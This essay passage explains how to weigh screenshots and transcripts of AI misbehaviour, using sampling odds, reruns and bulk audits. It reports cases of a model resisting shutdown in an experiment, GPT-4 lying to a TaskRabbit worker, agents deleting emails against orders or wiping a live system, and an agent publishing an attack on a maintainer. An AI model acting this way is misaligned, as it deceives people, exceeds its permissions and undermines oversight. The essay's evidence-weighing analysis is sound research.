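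Random logs can't fully replace the discarded samples, however. Five million ordinary conversations can show how often Claude's users get lyrics, but not how many attempts the publishers' lawyers needed to find each example. The lawyers' failed prompts would show that, but they would reveal very little about ordinary use because they were written for a lawsuit.

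## Judging a transcript someone else has published

Most people who come across a striking transcript have only a screenshot and perhaps a caption, with no way to get the company's logs. In August 2025, for example, people shared posts in which Google's model Gemini failed at a coding task and called itself a disgrace. Windows Central reported that Google blamed a looping bug that affected less than 1% of Gemini's traffic. That figure covers everything people use Gemini for, so the rate among users whose code kept failing may have been much higher.

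### Three different claims

A reader could conclude from such a post that Gemini can write this way, that it often does, or that it has a lasting tendency to despair when it fails. These claims need very different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can write this | One genuine transcript, with enough context to show that the user didn't ask for it |
| The model often writes this | A count of unselected replies from a stated context |
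| The model has a stable tendency to write this | Counts from many different contexts, with suitable comparisons |

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) went beyond anecdotes like the Gemini posts and provided evidence for the other two claims. They gave nine models various tasks, including impossible number puzzles, and told them several times that their answers were wrong. Another model scored each reply from 0 (calm) to 10 (complete breakdown). The largest model they tested from Gemma, Google's family of open models, scored 5 or more in over 70% of eight-turn conversations, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

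That supports the word "often", but only in conversations where the user keeps rejecting the answers. Gemma's average score was 1.5 on the first turn and 5.5 on the eighth. When the conversations began with ordinary requests from real users, no model scored 5 or more before the third turn. So someone who asks Gemma a single question will probably never get a despairing reply.

There is also fairly good evidence that Gemma tends to write distressed text under pressure. The distress appeared with puzzles and ordinary requests, and with polite and rude users. Even with reassuring remarks in the prompts, 10.5% of Gemma's replies to the puzzles scored 5 or more. But the main tests all involved rejection, so they don't show that Gemma is gloomy in general. They also can't show whether it feels anything.

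A high rate in one context doesn't establish a tendency. Järviniemi and colleagues give the example of a model that interferes with its own shutdown in an experiment. The model may have a general drive to preserve itself, but researchers designed the scenario to produce that behaviour, and a sufficiently well-designed scenario might get the model to do almost anything. One way to test for such a drive is to remove the threat of shutdown, keep everything else the same, and see whether the interference becomes rarer.

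One study systematically varied 12 features of its scenarios. Six should matter to a model that acts strategically, such as whether it faces replacement. The other six have no special connection with strategy, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text. The two groups explained the models' misbehaviour about equally well. One of the largest effects came from stating a goal in the system prompt, which screenshots rarely show.

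### What one hit is worth

To decide how much a published example should change their minds, readers can compare the hypothesis that the behaviour appears in 10% of the model's replies to a given context with the hypothesis that it appears in 0.1%. If the rate is $p$, the chance of getting at least one example (a hit) in $n$ independent replies is $1-(1-p)^n$. The table gives this chance under each hypothesis, and the ratio between the two.

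| Samples drawn | Chance of a hit if the rate is 10% | Chance of a hit if the rate is 0.1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 100 to 1 |
| 10 | 65% | 1.0% | 65 to 1 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 4.9% | 20 to 1 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1 to 1 |

Readers can use the ratio to work out how far to move from their earlier belief. A reader might initially think the lower rate is 20 times as likely as the higher one. After a hit in a single unselected sample, they should favour the higher rate by 5 to 1. After a hit from 50 samples, they should consider the two rates about equally likely. After a hit from 1,000, they should still favour the lower rate by nearly 13 to 1.

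These ratios apply when the explorer shows one hit without revealing how many others there were. A full count is more informative and can reverse the conclusion. If exactly one reply in 50 contained the behaviour, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 1.7 to 1, because a rate of 10% would produce about five such replies on average. The ratio is the same if the explorer rerolled until the behaviour appeared and it first appeared in the 50th reply.

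### When nobody gives the count

Readers usually have to guess how many samples the explorer drew, and even a slight suspicion of heavy sampling greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the explorer drew one reply and allows a 10% chance that they drew 1,000. The reader also assumes that the explorer would have posted nothing without a hit. If the behaviour's rate is 10%, the chance that a post appears is

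$$0.9 \times 10\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 19\%$$

If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 63\% \approx 6.4\%$$

The ratio is therefore about 3 to 1. Averaging the ratios in the table would give about 90 to 1, which is wrong because people who draw 1,000 replies are much more likely to find something to post. If the true rate is 0.1%, they would publish almost 99% of the posts.

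The same problem arises if nobody rerolls but thousands of people ask the same question and only those who get a hit post it. With 5,000 users, the chance that at least one gets a hit is 99.3% even at the lower rate, so a single post is almost no evidence of which rate is right. The number of posts would be better evidence, since about 500 users would get a hit at the higher rate and only about five at the lower. But to use it, a reader has to know how many people asked and what share of those with a hit posted it. In *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed users' complaints about models' stock phrases and flattery, but declined to estimate from them how common these habits are, because nobody knows how many conversations the complaints were drawn from.

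Different users also write different prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general formula for the chance of at least one hit:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that the reply to the $i$th prompt contains the behaviour. They note that a few prompts with a high $p_i$ often account for much of the total. For example, suppose 990 people each write a prompt that produces the behaviour once in 10,000 replies, and ten people each write one that produces it 20% of the time. The chance that at least one person sees the behaviour is 90%, but it would be 9% without those ten. A widely shared screenshot of the behaviour then probably comes from one of the ten, and most readers would never get anything like it from their own prompts.

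### Everything else that would have counted

Even an honest sample count of one can mislead. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains the reason with examples from psychology. Some researchers run many tests and report the best, but Gelman and Loken think it is more common to run just one test and choose it after seeing the data. These researchers don't feel that they are fishing for a result, yet they would have run a different, equally reasonable test if the data had been different.

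One of their examples is a 2011 study of extrasensory perception in which students seemed to foresee the position of erotic pictures but not of other pictures. The researcher could also have claimed success if the students had done better with the other pictures or had improved in the second half of the session.

People who post transcripts are often in a similar position. A user who chats without a plan and shares whatever is surprising can get something worth posting without rerolling, because many kinds of reply would qualify: a threat, a joke, a confession or an expression of despair. If there are 20 such kinds, and each appears independently in 1% of replies, a conversation of ten replies has an 87% chance of containing at least one ($1 - 0.99^{200}$).

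Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, argues that one has to know which analyses researchers would have run on different data, as well as how many they ran. A reader of a transcript can likewise ask what else the explorer would have posted.

This changes the odds the reader should start from, but not the ratio of 100 to 1 for a behaviour that appeared in a single unselected reply. A reader who first suspects that a model is prone to despair after reading a despairing transcript should start with low odds, because they had no more reason beforehand to expect despair than any of the other 19 surprises.

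A theory about a model's character can also be so flexible that every reply fits it. Someone who believes a model has hidden feelings may see a warm reply as those feelings showing, a cold reply as training suppressing them, and a mixed reply as a conflict between the two. If no reply would have counted against the belief, none can do much to support it.

### Four checks, in order

These checks start with the quickest, and some of the most widely shared Moltbook screenshots would have failed the first one.

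A reader can start by finding the original post, for example by searching for an unusual sentence from the transcript. It may include a longer screenshot, a date or a share link, and the thread below it may contain an explanation missing from later copies.

In early 2026, an AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a popular programming library, after the project rejected the agent's code. A screenshot of that post can't show whether the agent's owner had asked for it. But Shambaugh published his own account, and *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports that the owner later released the agent's system prompt, which contained no explicit instruction to behave like that.

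Checking the source can also weaken a story. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 says the model got a worker from the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out, by claiming to be blind. People often cite this as an AI deciding to deceive someone. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website, because the model couldn't browse. OpenAI hasn't published the prompts or the transcript, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

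Second, a reader can ask the explorer what else was in the model's context, how many replies they drew, and what the others were like. Asking whether the transcript is real is less useful, because the answer is yes even if the explorer discarded 500 replies. Without a count, the transcript is weak evidence of how often the model replies this way.

Third, a reader can look for signs of joins and edits. If a reply refers to an earlier remark that isn't there, or answers a question nobody asked, some turns may be missing. A sudden change in the length, layout or spelling of the replies may mark a join between sessions or models. In a screenshot, the date and the model's name should match the caption, and the font and spacing should be the same throughout.

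These signs aren't conclusive. Models sometimes refer to remarks that nobody made, so an unedited chat can seem to have gaps. A careful editor may leave no visible traces, and the LaMDA interview reads smoothly across several of its joins.

Fourth, the reader can rerun the prompt many times. This takes the most work, but it is the only check that measures how often the behaviour occurs. The reader should use the same model and settings, supply all the known context, start a new chat each time, and keep memory off unless it was part of the original context. To avoid selecting results themselves, they should decide in advance how many runs to do and what will count as a hit, then record every result.

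### What reruns can't rule out

A reader who gets no hits in $m$ reruns may simply have been unlucky. The highest rate that would still give such a result at least 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/m} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

| Reruns without a hit | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 30 reruns without a hit, the behaviour could still appear in nearly one reply in ten. But the result favours a rate of 0.1% over a rate of 10% by about 23 to 1, which is enough to cancel out the evidence from a published hit from 50 samples. Two hits in 30 would favour the 10% rate by about 540 to 1.

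Reruns can also fail because the model has changed. By the time many people read about Gemini calling itself a disgrace, Google had already released updates meant to reduce the problem. A model can also change without changing its name. Wu and colleagues record that on 25 September 2026, three days after releasing MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Xiaomi replaced it with a version less prone to repetition under the same name. Anyone who tried after that to reproduce a repetitive transcript from the first three days would have been testing a different model.

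Missing context has the same effect. If the model had memories of earlier chats, or the user had spent an hour rejecting its answers, a reader who types in only the last question is testing the model under different conditions. The same prompt can also give different results in a company's app and through its programming interface, because the app adds its own instructions and settings.

A published rate will often fall on retesting, even with the same model and context. Suppose an explorer tries 100 prompts, draws ten replies to each, and publishes the prompt that produced a behaviour most often. If every prompt produces the behaviour 10% of the time, there is still a 72% chance that at least one of them will produce it in four or more of its ten replies. The explorer then honestly reports a rate of 40% that was due to luck, and readers who rerun the prompt get about 10%.

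If the reruns produce the behaviour, they are better evidence than the published transcript, and it no longer matters much whether that transcript was genuine.

### Audits of many conversations

Most readers won't run a prompt 30 times, but researchers have begun to audit conversations in bulk. In *AI conversation audit*, Scherr (2026) had three OpenAI models generate 1,320 replies to health questions. Half the questions were neutral, and the other half added that the user had seen a social media influencer do something related. Scherr drew 20 replies for each combination of topic, wording and model, and analysed all of them.

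Mentioning an influencer made the replies about 17 words longer on average and slightly harder to read, but the effect on length varied widely by model. Scherr's estimates imply that replies from GPT-4o became about 26 words shorter, while those from GPT-5.2-thinking became about 51 words longer. Since an added clause can lengthen one model's replies and shorten another's, it is worth asking an explorer for the exact wording and model.

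Scherr wrote all the prompts, so the audit doesn't show what influencers type or how reliable their posted chats are. Scherr also used the programming interface and cautions that people may get different replies in the ChatGPT app.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues studied transcripts that people had posted on X, looking for signs of scheming and related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. They define scheming as an AI covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users didn't intend. They collected about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that matched their search terms and had images or share links. A language model picked out 183,420 that might be relevant, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9.

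Only 895 posts scored 5 or more. After the researchers merged reports of the same event, 698 incidents remained, 74% of them with the minimum score of 5. In one incident, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. The researchers call such cases "real-world proofs of existence", which is reasonable for the genuine ones.

It is hard to know how many of the posts are genuine. The researchers told the scoring model to mark down jokes, adverts and implausible claims, but a convincing fake would pass that filter. On 52 posts, the model agreed with two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. Like the model, though, the experts saw only the posts and their images, so the comparison can't show whether either can recognise a doctored screenshot or a missing instruction.

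Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while possibly relevant posts rose only 1.7-fold. The researchers admit that the increase could reflect a change in the models, wider use of agents, or more people reporting problems. They can't calculate a rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many conversations contained no incident. They expect many cases go unreported, which is very likely, but counting them still wouldn't give a rate.

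### The chimpanzee who signed "water bird"

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming to earlier research on ape language, which relied too much on striking examples. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs from American Sign Language. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Many people took this as evidence that she could combine words to describe something new.

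But she may have been naming the water and then the bird. To judge that, a reader would need to know how many other pairs of signs she had made and how many meant nothing. If one random pair in 200 (an invented figure) would seem apt to a fond observer, 1,000 random pairs would almost certainly include at least one that did.

The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would act as an interpreter for wild ones. He recorded every interaction between Nim and his trainers and counted the signs. From the recordings, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs that asked for an orange over and over. After Terrace published these results in 1979, funding for the field collapsed.

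Terrace's counts resemble a full log. Washoe's observers were like explorers who remember one reply in a thousand, and Nim's trainers were like a user whose questions hint at the answer. Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in research on scheming, where discussion often centres on the most alarming examples. They recommend that researchers publish every such example with a count of how often the behaviour occurred and a clear description of the circumstances.

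The comparison isn't perfect, as they acknowledge, because AI systems improve quickly and apes don't. By the time a thorough study is published, nobody may be using the model it tested. But AI researchers have less excuse than the Gardners did for relying on a single observation. The Gardners couldn't repeat Washoe's first encounter with a swan, whereas anyone with access to a model can give it the same context a thousand times in an afternoon.

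### What a single example can prove

Some claims can be judged without knowing how many replies were sampled. If a company says its model never gives users a certain kind of reply, one verified example from an ordinary conversation refutes the claim, even if it took 10,000 samples to get. One reply can also demonstrate some abilities. A correct proof of a difficult theorem shows that the model can find such a proof, however many attempts failed first, provided that the answer wasn't already in the context.

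Rare behaviour also matters when millions of people use a model, because even an unlikely reply will reach some of them. Jones and colleagues point out that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while the public sends models billions a day. They developed a way to estimate the risk in a large set of prompts from a much smaller one. For one group of unwanted replies, they used 900 prompts to predict the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

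Researchers also search for rare examples on purpose. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for finding transcripts that contain a given behaviour and that the model could plausibly have written without special prompting. None of the earlier training methods tested did better than simply sampling until the behaviour appears and then training a copy of the model on those examples.

The severity of the behaviour also matters. In one incident that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, a coding agent deleted a site's entire live system, including two and a half years of student submissions. A programmer who reads about this has good reason to check their backups and restrict what their own agent can delete, even if nobody has measured how often this happens. It is much less clear that the agent was scheming, and the researchers accept that a misunderstanding could explain the deletion.

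Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes are useful for pointing out possible dangers, but argue against stopping there. They make a comparison with a tennis player who calls a good serve out. Spectators can't tell whether the player is cheating or made an honest mistake until they see whether it keeps happening. Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a model that can do harm but follows instructions poses a different order of risk from one that tends to do harm unprompted.

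That distinction matters less when the users are strangers, since some of them will ask for something harmful. But it matters a great deal to a reader who wants to predict what a model will do in their own conversations, and a single example can't settle it. The company that runs the model can judge better, because it can search its logs and count how often the same behaviour occurs.
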